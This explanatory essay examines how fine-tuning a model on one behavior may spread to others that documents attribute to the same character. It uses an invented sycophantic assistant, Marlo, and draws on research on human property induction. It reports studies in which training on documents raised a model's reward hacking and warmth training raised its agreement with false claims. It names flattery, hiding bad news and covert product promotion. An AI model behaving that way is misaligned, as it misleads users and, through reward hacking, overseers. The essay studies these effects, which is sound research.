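# How fine-tuned dispositions spread to untrained behaviors described only in text

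## The question and the comparison with human induction

A large language model is a program that predicts how a piece of text is likely to continue. Companies turn these models into assistants by training them further on chosen examples, a step called fine-tuning. Fine-tuning often changes behavior that the examples don't cover. For instance, a model trained to sound warmer may also start agreeing with false statements, even though the examples were chosen to change only its tone.

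Some of these side effects may depend on documents in the model's earlier training. If those documents attribute a set of behaviors to one character, and a developer then fine-tunes the model to show one of those behaviors, the model may also adopt some of the others. The question is which others it adopts, and whether anyone could have predicted them.

Psychologists have studied a similar problem since the 1970s. People who are told that robins have a certain kind of bone readily infer that sparrows have it too, but are far less sure about whales. How far people extend a property depends on how similar the animals are, how typical they are of their category, and how varied the known cases are. These factors may not predict the effects of fine-tuning, because the two situations differ in important ways.

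### Stages of training

In pretraining, a developer runs the model over an enormous body of books, news articles, code and forum threads. The developer adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it predicts each next token (a word or part of a word) slightly better. To predict text about people, the model needs some representation of people. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which David writes an ex-colleague a lukewarm reference because he wants the same job himself. To continue the story well, a model has to represent what David wants and what he is hiding. The paper calls the characters that a model learns to simulate "personas". In post-training, which comes next, the developer supplies dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" and adjusts the parameters until the Assistant's replies are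 closer to the ones the developer prefers.

Document training applies the pretraining method to a small, chosen set of texts that describe behaviors but contain no examples of the model performing them. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) had one model write 1,000 documents about each of three invented characters, in the style of encyclopedia entries, research notes, FAQs, plain web prose, novel excerpts and news articles. They mixed these with an equal number of words of ordinary educational web text and trained all the parameters of a second model on the mixture.

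Behavior fine-tuning uses pairs of prompts and responses in which the response shows the behavior. For a character who loves owls, Hahm and colleagues generated 1,000 questions about the model's favorite animal, each with an answer naming the owl. They used LoRA, a common and efficient method that trains only a small set of added parameters, and scored the model only on how well it predicted the answers.

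The spread of dispositions needs explaining because the two procedures reward different things. Training on a document that says a character loves owls makes the model better at predicting text about that character, but it doesn't reward the model for naming an owl when a user asks the model for its favorite animal.

### Measuring a disposition

A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way across many prompts, so a single transcript cannot establish it. Researchers measure it with an expression rate, the share of sampled responses that a judge marks as showing the behavior. Hahm and colleagues wrote ten questions per behavior, none of which hinted at the answer, and sampled ten responses to each. A separate model labeled each response YES, NO or REFUSAL, given the question and a written criterion. Only YES counted as showing the behavior, and refusals stayed in the denominator.

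Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, use the same measure, which they call the "persona elicitation rate". Their judge can also label output as incoherent or badly repetitive, and they discard any evaluation in which such output reaches 25 percent. This is sensible because heavy fine-tuning can damage a model so much that its answers no longer express anything in particular.

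The wording of the criterion can change the measured rate a good deal. In one case Hahm and colleagues counted a response only if it named both quantum mechanics and quantum computing as the model's main research interests, and no other field, so a reply that added biology would score as a NO. The choice of judge seems to matter less, at least here, since two other models judging the same 4,800 stored responses gave the same pattern of results. Sampling error is also larger than it looks. With 100 independent responses and a true rate of 50 percent, the standard error is five percentage points, and ten answers to the same question are not really independent.

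### An invented example: Marlo

Suppose that a developer writes a large set of documents about an assistant called Marlo. (Marlo is invented for illustration, as are all the figures about it below.) According to the documents, Marlo has four habits:

- It flatters people about their essays (F).
- It agrees with false claims (G).
- It hides bad news (H).
- It recommends one particular brand of tea (R).

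These four habits form a described category, a set of behaviors that training documents attribute to one character under one heading. The developer trains a model on the documents and then fine-tunes it on examples of flattery alone, without mentioning Marlo in the prompts. Flattery is the trained behavior, while agreeing with false claims, hiding bad news and recommending the tea are untrained behaviors, which the model has been exposed to only through text, if at all. The question is which of these untrained behaviors the model will now show.

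Agreement with false claims seems the safest prediction, because people use one word, sycophancy, for both that and flattery. Hiding bad news is slightly less closely related to flattery, but it also spares the user's feelings at the expense of the truth. Recommending the tea is connected to flattery only through Marlo. It is therefore the most informative of the three behaviors, because if a model fine-tuned on flattery begins to recommend the tea, the documents are probably the cause.

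Even flattery and agreement may be less alike than they seem. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) distinguishes agreement, which concerns whether a model adopts the user's position, from praise, which concerns how highly it rates the position or the person. A model can do either without the other. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, looked for the two behaviors inside several models. For each behavior, they took the average difference in internal activity between responses with and without it, then added that difference back in while the model was answering. Boosting praise this way left agreement with false claims almost unchanged, and the reverse also held. Their intervention does not involve training, so it cannot settle whether fine-tuning on flattery would spread to agreement, but it is a reason to be cautious about assuming similarity, since behaviors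 that people group under one label may be very different inside the model.

### Fine-tuning as property induction

Property induction is judging whether a property known to hold for some categories also holds for others. Osherson, Wilkie and colleagues (1990) study it in *Category-based induction* using short arguments such as "Grizzly bears love onions. Therefore, all bears love onions." The first sentence is the premise and the second is the conclusion. An argument is strong to the extent that believing the premise leads a person to believe the conclusion, and experimenters usually measure this by asking people for a rating.

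The Marlo case fits this form fairly well:

| Property induction | Fine-tuning on Marlo's flattery |
|---|---|
| Category | The four habits that the documents attribute to Marlo |
| Premise | Flattery, the trained behavior |
| Conclusion | Agreeing with false claims, hiding bad news or recommending the tea |
| Property | "The model does this" |
| Strength of the argument | Rise in the expression rate of the untrained behavior |

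Under this mapping, regularities in human judgment become predictions about models. *Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models* (Han, Ransom and colleagues, 2023) lists several. People extend a property more readily to a conclusion that resembles the premise, so Marlo's training should spread more to agreement with false claims than to the tea. They find an argument stronger when the premise is a typical member of the category, so training a habit that is central to Marlo should bring out the others more than training an incidental one. They also often find an argument stronger when its premises differ from one another (premise diversity).

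Predictions based on diversity and similarity can conflict. Suppose the developer fine-tunes a model on two habits and wants to know whether it will also hide bad news. Based on diversity, this is more likely after training on flattery and the tea habit, because they have so little in common. But flattery and agreement with false claims are both closer to hiding bad news, so similarity predicts a stronger effect from that pair. Predicting which pair has the stronger effect requires a model of generalization that weighs diversity against similarity.

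### Where the mapping may fail

The first problem with the comparison is the property. Experimenters in this tradition prefer "blank" properties, such as having sesamoid bones, about which participants know nothing useful. *Similarity, plausibility, and judgments of probability* (1993) reports that with blank properties, people judge by the similarity between premise and conclusion. With a familiar property, such as being able to bite through wire, they also consider how plausible the premise and the conclusion are in themselves. "The model does this" is not blank, because pretraining text contains plenty about what assistants do, and post-training has already encouraged some behaviors and discouraged others. A habit may fail to appear because it is implausible in an assistant, however close it is to the trained one.

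A second difficulty is that fine-tuning changes the model being studied, whereas people only rate arguments. A participant can accept the premise that grizzly bears love onions as soon as they read it. A model has to acquire it through gradient updates, which are many small changes to its parameters that improve its predictions, and this can go wrong. For one of their models, Hahm and colleagues had to raise the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, tenfold before the trained behavior took hold properly. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) cites work by Mayne and colleagues showing that models can also fail to learn negations in their training data. Training on the statement that Marlo never recommends coffee might therefore have an effect that no reader would expect.

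*Latent Taxonomies* (Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues, 2026) trained models on made-up creatures with made-up properties and used the probability of a property, given a creature's name, as the measure of an argument's strength. This method is closer to fine-tuning than a questionnaire is. When training continued on ordinary text without the made-up facts, both the facts and the generalizations built on them decayed within a few hundred steps.

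The comparison with human induction is less clear when behaviors spread in only one direction. For one of the characters in *Behavioral Couplings*, training on the first behavior brought out the second, but training on the second did not bring out the first. People show asymmetries too. They tend to find an argument from a typical member of a category to an unusual one stronger than the reverse. But Hahm and colleagues suspect that their result arose because the training responses were written in a style that competed with the missing behavior. When people rate arguments, the task has no equivalent of that style.

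Marks and colleagues offer a reason to think the comparison with human induction may still hold. They propose that training on a response y to a prompt x makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would say y in response to x. If they are right, fine-tuning resembles weighing evidence about who the Assistant is. Documents supply further evidence about the available characters.

Marlo flatters people about their essays, but so do many ordinary characters in pretraining text, who also agree with whatever they hear. On the same account, training on flattery could move the model toward that general type, and it would then agree with false claims even without the Marlo documents.

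There is good evidence that something of this kind happens. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) fine-tuned five models on real conversations whose responses they had rewritten to sound warmer while keeping the content. They added no documents about any character. When users stated a false belief along with their question, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. So if a model fine-tuned on Marlo's flattery starts to endorse false claims, this alone is weak evidence that the documents had any effect.

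### Four training conditions

Training on documents alone can also change a model's behavior. In the preliminary study *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on texts that discussed reward hacking (earning a high score while violating the intent of a request) without demonstrating it. In the largest model of one series, documents portraying the assistant Claude as prone to reward hacking raised the rate from 4.7 to 9.1 percent.

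To separate these influences, an experimenter needs four versions of the same model: one with neither kind of training, one with the documents only, one with the fine-tuning only, and one with both. For Marlo, the expression rates might come out like this:

| Untrained behavior | Neither | Documents only | Fine-tuning on flattery only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with false claims (G) | 5% | 10% | 30% | 42% |
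| Hides bad news (H) | 4% | 15% | 5% | 16% |
| Recommends the tea (R) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |

The full table supports the conclusion that a habit spread from flattery through the documents only for the tea habit, though the last column alone would suggest it for all three. Hiding bad news increases with the documents and barely changes with fine-tuning. Agreement with false claims increases mostly because of the flattery training, with or without Marlo.

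The quantity of interest is how much more fine-tuning does after the documents than it does without them:

joint effect = (both − documents only) − (fine-tuning only − neither)

This gives 50 points for the tea, zero for hiding bad news and 7 for agreement with false claims. The 7 points could be noise, because with 100 independent responses per cell, the standard error of that figure is nearly 8 points. The result also depends on the scale, because a move from 5 to 10 percent can be considered bigger than a move from 30 to 35. Mukherjee and colleagues convert rates to a probit scale before comparing them. This scale places each rate at the point on a bell curve that has that share of the area to its left, which stretches out differences near 0 and 100 percent. On this scale, the joint effect for agreement with false claims disappears, while the effect for the tea remains large.

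Each arm of the design can have a better control than leaving the training out. Hu and colleagues wrote a second set of documents in which Claude never reward hacks, with similar frequencies of the relevant keywords. These documents lowered the rate to 3.5 percent in the same large model, so the content of the claims mattered, not just exposure to the topic. Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned three of their models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style and did not find the consistent loss of accuracy that warmth training had produced. The equivalent controls for Marlo would be documents about an assistant with the opposite habits and fine-tuning on blunt comments about essays.

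If the fine-tuned model never mentions the tea, the experimenter should first ask it what Marlo recommends. A model that cannot answer may never have learned the description, in which case the null result would not be evidence about how dispositions spread. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) found in *Believe It or Not* that document training often, but not always, implants a genuine belief in the stated facts.

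## What experiments on people found

In a typical experiment on property induction, a participant reads that robins have sesamoid bones and rates how likely it is that sparrows have them too. Some experimenters ask for a percentage instead, or present two arguments and ask which is stronger. Participants know little about these "blank" properties, so they have to rely on what they know about the animals. Their answers therefore show which relations between animals matter to them.

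*Properties of inductive reasoning* (Heit, 2000) reviewed 25 years of this research. Most of it concerns animals, because people already have rich and well-studied categories for living things. A behavioral tendency such as flattering people differs from an anatomical feature such as a bone, so it matters how far the findings hold outside studies of animals. Several have turned out to be less general than they first seemed.

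### Similarity and typicality

Rips (1975), in *Inductive judgments about natural categories*, ran three experiments with 404 undergraduates. Participants imagined an island where one species had a new contagious disease, and they estimated what proportion of each other species also had it. To predict their estimates, Rips used a map that placed more similar animals closer together. The map also included the category itself, such as "bird", and animals close to it counted as typical.

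Estimates were higher when the two species were similar. When rabbits had the disease, for example, people gave higher estimates for dogs than for bears. Estimates were also higher when the species with the disease was typical of its category, even after Rips allowed for similarity. Rein, Goldwater and Markman recount in *What is typical about the typicality effect in category-based induction?* that people estimated that 32 percent of geese had the disease when they learned that sparrows had it, but only 17 percent when they learned that eagles had it. Sparrows and eagles are about equally similar to geese, but sparrows are more typical birds.

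Rips proposed that when people know little about a property, they assume it follows the same pattern as properties they know better. A sparrow shares most of its familiar properties with other birds, so people expect it to share an unfamiliar one too.

The typicality of the species in the conclusion made no difference. Other things being equal, people were as willing to extend the disease to geese as to blue jays. This would explain the asymmetry between typical and unusual members. An argument from robins to geese should be stronger than one from geese to robins, because the similarity is the same in both directions but robins are more typical birds to start from.

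The evidence for this asymmetry is weaker than its prominence in the literature suggests. Osherson and colleagues asked people to choose between an argument from mice to bats and one from bats to mice, and the answers split about evenly. They found a reliable preference only after telling participants that one argument is always at least slightly better than the other.

Later experiments also found that the typicality of the conclusion has a small effect. This effect is hard to detect when the premise is a very typical animal, because any species similar to it is also typical. The experimenters therefore chose moderately typical premises, such as vultures, and paired each with two conclusions that were about equally similar to it, one typical (sparrows) and one less so (quail). Participants preferred the argument with the more typical conclusion 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent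 expected by chance. A character's central habits might therefore be slightly easier to bring out than its peripheral ones, whichever habit the developer trains.

It is also unclear what typicality means for categories other than birds. A sparrow is both an average bird and a good example of one, but the best example of a diet food has no calories and tastes great, while the average one has some calories and tastes mediocre. Rein and colleagues gave 46 students short descriptions of ideal and average members of 24 categories. The students rated how good an example each one was, and estimated what percentage of the rest of the category would share its "property X". They rated the ideal job a better example than the average job (6.8 against 5.1 on an 11-point scale), but expected more of the other jobs to share the average job's property (6.1 against 4.4). In general, average members supported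 stronger inferences, even in categories where people rated the ideal as more typical.

A character in a set of documents could easily be a category of this kind. The habit readers would pick as most characteristic of Marlo may be an extreme one that has little in common with the other three. These results suggest that a developer predicting how far a habit will spread should consider how close it is to the others on average, rather than how well it sums up the character.

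Typicality may not be a separate factor from similarity. One pair of experiments replaced animals with drawings of rocket ships from two invented categories. The most typical rocket in a category had all four of the category's usual features (such as narrow wings and a pointed nose cone), while an atypical one had only two. A cutaway showed that the two rockets contained different kinds of internal parts. Participants then saw another rocket that shared three visible features with each, and guessed which part was inside it. They showed no preference for the part from the typical rocket, but they did prefer it when the new rocket was more similar to the typical one. The same participants showed the usual typicality effect when they rated verbal arguments about real categories.

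The effect with real animals may come from small differences in similarity that earlier experimenters failed to remove. It may also depend on what people have learned about birds over a lifetime, and nobody has such knowledge of made-up rockets. Either explanation makes typicality a doubtful predictor for a character like Marlo, whose habits are also made up.

### Inferences from several cases

Osherson and colleagues also studied arguments with more than one premise and arguments whose conclusion covers a whole category. The table gives a sample pair for each main effect.

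| Effect | Argument that people tended to find stronger | Argument that they found weaker |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | Robins use serotonin as a neurotransmitter, so sparrows do | Robins do, so geese do |
| Typicality | Robins have more potassium in their blood than humans, so all birds do | Penguins do, so all birds do |
| Diversity | Hippos and hamsters require vitamin K for the liver to function, so all mammals do | Hippos and rhinos do, so all mammals do |
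| Number of premises | Raccoons, leopards, skunks, tigers and giraffes have a property, so all animals do | Skunks, tigers and giraffes do, so all animals do |
| Weakening by an added premise | Flies require traces of magnesium to reproduce, so bees do | Flies and orangutans do, so bees do |
| Inclusion fallacy | Robins secrete uric acid crystals, so all birds do | Robins do, so ostriches do |

Some of these preferences are very strong. In the typicality pair, over 90 percent of participants chose the argument about robins. The pair for number of premises comes from a picture version that López and colleagues gave to children. Nine-year-olds preferred the longer list, but five-year-olds did not, even when the experimenter counted the animals for them.

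The diversity effect makes sense if people judge how much of the category the premises represent. Hippos and rhinos resemble many of the same mammals, so adding a rhino to a hippo helps little, while a hamster resembles many mammals that a hippo does not. But diverse premises can still represent a category poorly. Penguins and hummingbirds are very different from each other, but neither is much like an ordinary bird.

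People also look for diverse evidence when they can choose it. López told participants that lions had some property and asked which other animal they would test to find out whether all mammals had it. They consistently chose the animal less like a lion, such as a goat rather than a leopard.

An added premise can also weaken an argument. Osherson and colleagues explain the orangutan example by the category people think of. An argument from flies to bees makes people think of insects, and flies are typical insects. Adding orangutans as a premise makes animals the smallest category that includes all three, and neither flies nor orangutans are typical animals. In a similar example from Sloman, most people judged an argument from foxes and deer to weasels stronger than one from foxes and rhinos to weasels, though foxes and rhinos are the more diverse pair. Heit concludes that diverse premises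 usually strengthen an argument, but that too much diversity can weaken it.

This makes it harder to predict how a model will behave after a developer fine-tunes it on both flattery and the tea habit. The pair might work like hippos and hamsters, and suggest that the model has all of Marlo's habits. Or, like flies and orangutans, the two habits might have too little in common to suggest any category, and the model would then be less likely to hide bad news than after training on flattery alone. Both outcomes occur in the experiments on people, and the result seems to depend on which category the premises bring to mind.

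The inclusion fallacy is a logical error because ostriches are birds, so it cannot be more probable that all birds secrete uric acid crystals than that ostriches do. People seem to make the mistake because a robin is more similar to their idea of a bird than to an ostrich. So at least some of these regularities come from judging by similarity when probability gives a different answer, and a system that weighed the evidence correctly would not show them.

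### When people know more about the cases

Most participants in these experiments were American undergraduates, who know fairly little about animals and plants. People who know more about them often reason differently. In *A Relevance Theory of Induction*, Medin, Coley and colleagues describe a tree expert who had to judge which of two diseases was more likely to affect all trees. He chose a disease of river birches over one of white oaks, because birches are so susceptible that "if one gets it they all get it". On the next question he chose a disease of ginkgos, because ginkgos are so resistant that any disease that affects them must be powerful. He felt that he had contradicted himself, but stood by both answers.

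He used what he knew about each tree, so he had not really contradicted himself. This kind of knowledge can override both typicality and diversity. In one set of experiments with tree experts, none of the groups showed a typicality effect, and park maintenance workers tended to prefer the less diverse premises. The Itza' Maya of Guatemala, who know a great deal about local wildlife, also showed no diversity effect for mammals. Reasoning about plants, one participant argued that a disease of two kinds of tall palm would spread easily to the shorter palms below. But Itza' participants used diverse evidence where they had no better information. When López and colleagues asked them how they would check several bags of corn, they tended to prefer inspecting one cob from each of two bags to inspecting two from the same bag.

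Medin and colleagues suggest that people assume the premises are relevant to the conclusion and look for the reason. On this theory, people soon give even a blank property some meaning. If they are told that skunks have property X and asked whether zebras do too, they infer that X probably has to do with stripes, or with smell if they are asked about onions instead.

They tested the idea on 204 students in the United States, Australia and Belgium, who rated arguments on a nine-point scale. Some of the results:

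- Arguments that follow a causal path were stronger than the same arguments in reverse (4.69 against 4.12). It is easier to imagine lions getting a substance from gazelles than the other way round.
- A causal link between the premises weakened an argument slightly. Pairs such as robins and worms supported a broader conclusion less well (3.89) than less diverse pairs without such a link (4.10).
- Extra premises weakened an argument if they pointed to something that the conclusion lacked. Brown bears alone were a better basis for an inference to buffalo than brown bears, polar bears and grizzly bears together. Arguments of the single-premise kind averaged 5.17, and the longer ones 4.63.

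Some of the predictions failed. A causal link was about as persuasive as similarity, but not reliably more persuasive. The theory also implied that adding mosquitoes to an argument from humans to oaks would weaken it, because a mosquito can infect a human but not a tree. Arguments of this kind became stronger (4.19 with the addition, 3.79 without).

Medin and colleagues also predicted that a conspicuous shared feature could cancel the benefit of diversity, but this prediction has not held up well. Penguins and polar bears belong to different classes of animal, but both live in the cold, so people might infer less from them than from penguins and eagles. A later experiment confirmed that they do. But in new similarity ratings, people judged penguins to be more like polar bears (4.18 on a nine-point scale) than like eagles (3.18). By those ratings, penguins and eagles were the more diverse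 pair, and the apparent exception was an ordinary diversity effect. Across 13 pairs of animals, arguments were weaker when their two premises were more similar, with a correlation of −0.86. The exceptions that involve causal knowledge don't have this problem.

Tests of diversity on fine-tuned models could run into the same problem. Experimenters who call two behaviors diverse because they fall under different headings may predict the opposite of what happens. Before training begins, they need to measure how similar the behaviors are in a way that suits the task.

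Relevance could also matter for the choice of training examples. As with the three bears, more evidence of the same kind can make a property seem narrower, because people start to suspect that only bears have it. A model trained on a thousand examples of flattery that all concern essays might likewise learn something about essays rather than about Marlo. Pretraining text also contains so much about assistants that a model is closer to the tree expert than to the undergraduate. This is a reason to expect similarity and diversity to predict less well for familiar behaviors than for unfamiliar properties like sesamoid bones.

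### How the kind of property matters

Similarity also depends on what people are trying to infer. Heit and Rubinstein (1994), in *Similarity and property effects in inductive reasoning*, compared arguments about anatomy with arguments about behavior. When the property was a liver with two chambers, people generalized it more strongly from chickens to hawks than from tigers to hawks, because chickens and hawks are both birds. When it was a preference for feeding at night, the order reversed, because tigers and hawks both hunt and chickens do not.

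A bagel is both a bread and a breakfast food. Ross and Murphy found that people relied on groupings like bread for questions about a food's biochemistry, and on groupings like breakfast food for questions about when someone would eat it. Heit points out that no single measure of similarity can account for results like these, because the measure has to change with the property in question.

This matters a lot for fine-tuning, where the property is always a way of behaving. Blunt criticism of an essay and lavish praise for it share a topic and much of their vocabulary, but they are nearly opposite behaviors. Hiding a disappointing test result is on a different topic, but it resembles the praise in what it does for the user. By analogy with the hawks, the similarity between behaviors would matter most, and a measure that mostly picks up shared topics would give the wrong predictions.

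For some properties, greater similarity even makes an argument weaker. People are more convinced that German shepherds can bite through barbed wire when told that poodles can than when told that Dobermans can, though Dobermans are more like German shepherds. One explanation is that if a poodle can do it, a stronger dog surely can. Another, from Heit, is that people may already believe some other large, fierce dog can bite through wire, and a poodle adds more variety to the examples than a Doberman does.

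The equivalent for an assistant would be extreme or out-of-character behavior. Someone who learned that an assistant hides serious medical news would readily believe that it also hides a typing error, but would be much less sure about the reverse. If models generalize this way, fine-tuning on an unlikely behavior should also produce milder behaviors of the same type, even if they aren't especially similar to it.

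### Inferences about people

Experiments on what people infer about one another's traits and habits are closer to the Marlo case, but Heit reviews only a few. In one, Nisbett and colleagues told participants that one member of an island tribe, the Barratos, was obese. Participants were reluctant to conclude much about the other members. They drew much stronger conclusions from one member's skin color, and even stronger ones about an invented substance, "floridium", from one sample that conducted electricity. They were more confident about obesity when told of 3 or 20 obese members instead of one.

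People evidently expect some properties to vary more within a group than others, and this determines how many cases they need to see before they generalize. They treat obesity as a fact about an individual and electrical conductivity as a fact about a kind. A habit could be treated either way. If a document presents flattery as a quirk of Marlo's, it gives little reason to expect other habits. A document that describes Marlo as the sort of assistant who tells people what they want to hear gives much more reason, because it implies that the habits go together.

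The tribe study is still an imperfect parallel, because participants reasoned from one person to other people, whereas the Marlo question is whether one habit of a single character predicts another. Heit and Hahn came closer to this in an experiment with children aged 5 to 8. The children saw pictures of three different dolls that a girl named Jane played with (a china doll, a stuffed doll and a Cabbage Patch doll) and of three Barbie dolls that a girl named Danielle played with. They then had to say which girl would like to play with a baby doll. Across this and similar questions, such as one about hats, the children chose the person with the more varied collection 74 percent of the time.

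This suggests that even young children use diversity when they predict what someone will like. But the children may instead have matched the new doll to the most similar old one. A baby doll looks more like a Cabbage Patch doll than like a Barbie, so this would also lead them to choose Jane. A varied set of examples is more likely to include something close to the new case, so the same difficulty arises when a developer trains a model on varied behaviors and finds that they spread further.

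Choi, Nisbett and Smith found that variety also affected Korean university students' judgments about categories of both people and animals. They also found that making a category more salient affected Korean students' inferences about animals and American students' inferences about people. Medin and colleagues interpret this to mean that a reminder of a category helps most when people do not already tend to think in terms of it. The prompts in the Marlo example never mention Marlo, so a category that the model learned only from documents may need such a reminder before it has any effect.

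Sloman's work on explanations is perhaps the most useful for predicting habits. People find it plausible that if many ex-convicts work as bodyguards, many war veterans do too, because being tough and knowing how to fight would explain both. They are less convinced that if many ex-convicts are unemployed, many veterans are too, since the causes are probably different. Both arguments compare the same two groups, so the difference comes from the explanations rather than from how similar the groups are.

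A wish to please would explain all of Marlo's habits except the tea, which sounds more like the result of a sponsorship deal. The tea would fit with the other three if the documents gave one explanation for all four, for instance that Marlo's maker sells the tea and wants customers to stay in a good mood.

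## Formal models and what they predict for fine-tuning

To predict which of Marlo's habits will appear, a developer needs a formal model that combines similarity, typicality and diversity into a single score for each argument. Psychologists have built several, and they have different implications for what the documents contribute.

The models need numbers to work with. Suppose that people rated how similar Marlo's habits are, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical), with these results (invented, like the other figures about Marlo):

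| | F | G | H | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flatters people (F) | 1 | .8 | .5 | .2 |
| Agrees with false claims (G) | .8 | 1 | .6 | .2 |
| Hides bad news (H) | .5 | .6 | 1 | .3 |
| Recommends the tea (R) | .2 | .2 | .3 | 1 |

### Similarity and coverage

Osherson and colleagues proposed that people add up two quantities, in what they called the similarity-coverage model:

strength = α × similarity + (1 − α) × coverage

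The similarity term is the similarity between the conclusion and its closest premise. To calculate coverage, the model takes the smallest category that includes both the premises and the conclusion, finds each member's similarity to its closest premise, and averages the results. The weight α lies between 0 and 1. Medin and colleagues note that the model is unusually constrained, because α is its only free parameter and experimenters can collect the similarity ratings in a task separate from the arguments.

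If the conclusion is that the model has all of Marlo's habits, the prediction depends only on coverage. Fine-tuning on agreement with false claims alone gives a coverage of (.8 + 1 + .6 + .2) / 4 = .65. Flattery (.625) and hiding bad news (.60) are nearly as good. Only the tea habit is a much worse choice, with a coverage of (.2 + .2 + .3 + 1) / 4 = .425. Coverage accounts for typicality because a typical habit is more similar to the others on average.

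With two trained behaviors, each habit counts as close to whichever of them it resembles more:

| Habit | After training on F and G | After training on F and R |
|---|---|---|
| F | 1 | 1 |
| G | 1 | .8 |
| H | .6 | .5 |
| R | .2 | 1 |
| Coverage (average) | .70 | .825 |

The more varied pair covers the category better, just as hippos and hamsters cover mammals better than hippos and rhinos do. Part of the difference arises because each trained behavior scores 1 for similarity to itself, which doesn't help a developer predict untrained behaviors. But the more varied pair still scores higher when the average includes only untrained behaviors (.65 for F and R, .40 for F and G).

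For a specific conclusion, such as hiding bad news, the two pairs have these strengths:

- F and G: .6α + .70(1 − α)
- F and R: .5α + .825(1 − α)

The two are equal when α is about .56. Below that, flattery and the tea are the better pair, and above it, flattery and agreement are. When α is .5, the figures are .65 for F and G and .66 for F and R, a difference too small for any realistic experiment on expression rates to detect. There is also no obvious reason why a value of α that suits undergraduates judging mammals should suit a language model, so an experimenter would have to estimate it from some of the behaviors and then test it on others.

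Some comparisons don't depend on α, which makes them better tests of the model. Agreement and the tea have the same similarity to hiding bad news as flattery and agreement do (.6), but higher coverage (.85). The model therefore predicts that agreement and the tea are at least as good a pair for any α.

The model can also explain why adding a premise sometimes weakens an argument, as adding orangutans to flies does. An inference from flattery to hiding bad news might involve only the three habits that please the user, which flattery covers at .77. If the developer also trains the tea habit, the smallest category that fits includes all four habits. Coverage then rises to .825, so the argument does not weaken. But if the wider category included one more habit, with a similarity of .2 to both trained behaviors, coverage would fall to .70. The effect of adding the tea habit therefore depends on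 how many unrelated habits the wider category includes.

### Shared features without categories

Steven Sloman's feature-based model makes do without categories. It is a very small neural network with one input for each feature that a case might have and one output for the property. Sloman and Wisniewski (1992), in *Extending the Domain of a Feature-based Model of Property Induction*, set out its two steps. The network begins with all its weights at zero and learns each premise P by changing the weight w of every feature i:

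new wᵢ = wᵢ + (1 − wᵢ) × (1 − a(P)) × fᵢ(P)

Here fᵢ(P) is the value of feature i for the premise, and a(P) is how strongly the network already predicts the property for it. The factor (1 − wᵢ) keeps every weight between 0 and 1. The strength of the argument is then the network's output for the conclusion C:

strength = a(C) = Σ wᵢ fᵢ(C) / Σ fᵢ(C)²

If features are either present or absent, the denominator is the number of features the conclusion has. With one premise, the strength is the share of those features that the premise also has.

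Suppose that Marlo's habits have these features:

| Habit | Features |
|---|---|
| F | pleases the user, misleads the user |
| G | pleases the user, misleads the user, concerns a matter of fact |
| H | pleases the user, misleads the user, withholds information, concerns something serious |
| R | withholds information (about other brands), names a product, benefits Marlo's maker |

Flattery has two of the four features of hiding bad news, so the argument from flattery to hiding bad news has a strength of .5. The reverse argument has a strength of 1, because hiding bad news has both features of flattery. Sloman and Wisniewski explain such asymmetries by how much people know about each case. The argument is stronger when its conclusion is about the case they know less about. For instance, people often find an argument from tigers to buffaloes stronger than the reverse, and buffaloes have the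 smaller total in the feature ratings that the model uses.

This explanation differs from typicality, and Heit regards it as a weakness. The model predicts that a typical and an unusual animal are equally good premises if they share equally many features with the conclusion, but Rips found that the typical one was better.

The model usually predicts stronger generalization from diverse premises, though through its own mechanism. After it has learned flattery, its output for agreement is already 2/3, so learning agreement changes little. The one new feature, concerning a matter of fact, gets a weight of 1/3, but hiding bad news lacks that feature, so the strength for H stays at .5. If the second premise is the tea example instead, the model also links withholding information to the property, and the strength for H rises to .75. On this account, variety helps only when the added behavior shares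 a feature with the untrained one.

This model reproduces 11 of the 12 effects that Sloman considered. The exception is that an extra premise can weaken an argument, which never happens in the model. Sloman and Wisniewski suggest that the network's weights could decay slightly with each update, so that a feature would fade unless later premises also had it. If fine-tuning works like this, it would matter whether a developer trains two behaviors one after the other or mixes the examples.

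This model is mechanically the closest of the three to fine-tuning. Its learning rule is a simple relative of gradient descent, and because of the factor (1 − a(P)), it learns little from cases it already predicts. If the documents add one more feature to every habit, namely that Marlo has it, the model predicts that they will make the most difference to behaviors that otherwise share the least with the trained one. Flattery and the tea would then share one of the tea's four features, so the strength of the argument from flattery to the tea would rise from 0 to .25. The argument from flattery to hiding bad news would rise only from .5 to .6, and the one from flattery to agreement from .67 to .75.

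The model was meant for blank properties, which behaviors are not, so it may not apply to them. Sloman and Wisniewski partly addressed this by testing familiar properties that are hard to explain. For example, they asked 48 students how likely Siamese cats were to hate salted peanuts if collies do. Similarity predicted the answers about as well for these properties as for ones the students could explain, with correlations of .43 and .40 after adjusting for how likely the conclusion seemed beforehand. So similarity still helps predict judgments about familiar properties, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained.

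### Inference about how far the property extends

Bayesian models instead estimate which set of cases has the property. Heit illustrates this with a disease that affects cows and may affect sheep. A person might start by giving a 70 percent chance that it affects both animals, 5 percent that it affects only cows, 5 percent that it affects only sheep, and 20 percent that it affects neither. Learning that cows can get it rules out the last two possibilities. The probability that sheep can get it then rises from .75 to .70 / (.70 + .05) = .93. Heit suggests that the starting figures come from memory. If 20 known properties of animals come to mind and 14 are true of both cows and sheep, a new one has a 70 percent chance of being true of both.

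In general, a hypothesis h is a possible extension of the property, meaning a set of cases that have it. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each hypothesis after the examples:

P(h | examples) = P(examples | h) × P(h) / (the same product summed over all hypotheses)

The strength of an argument is the total probability of the hypotheses that include the conclusion.

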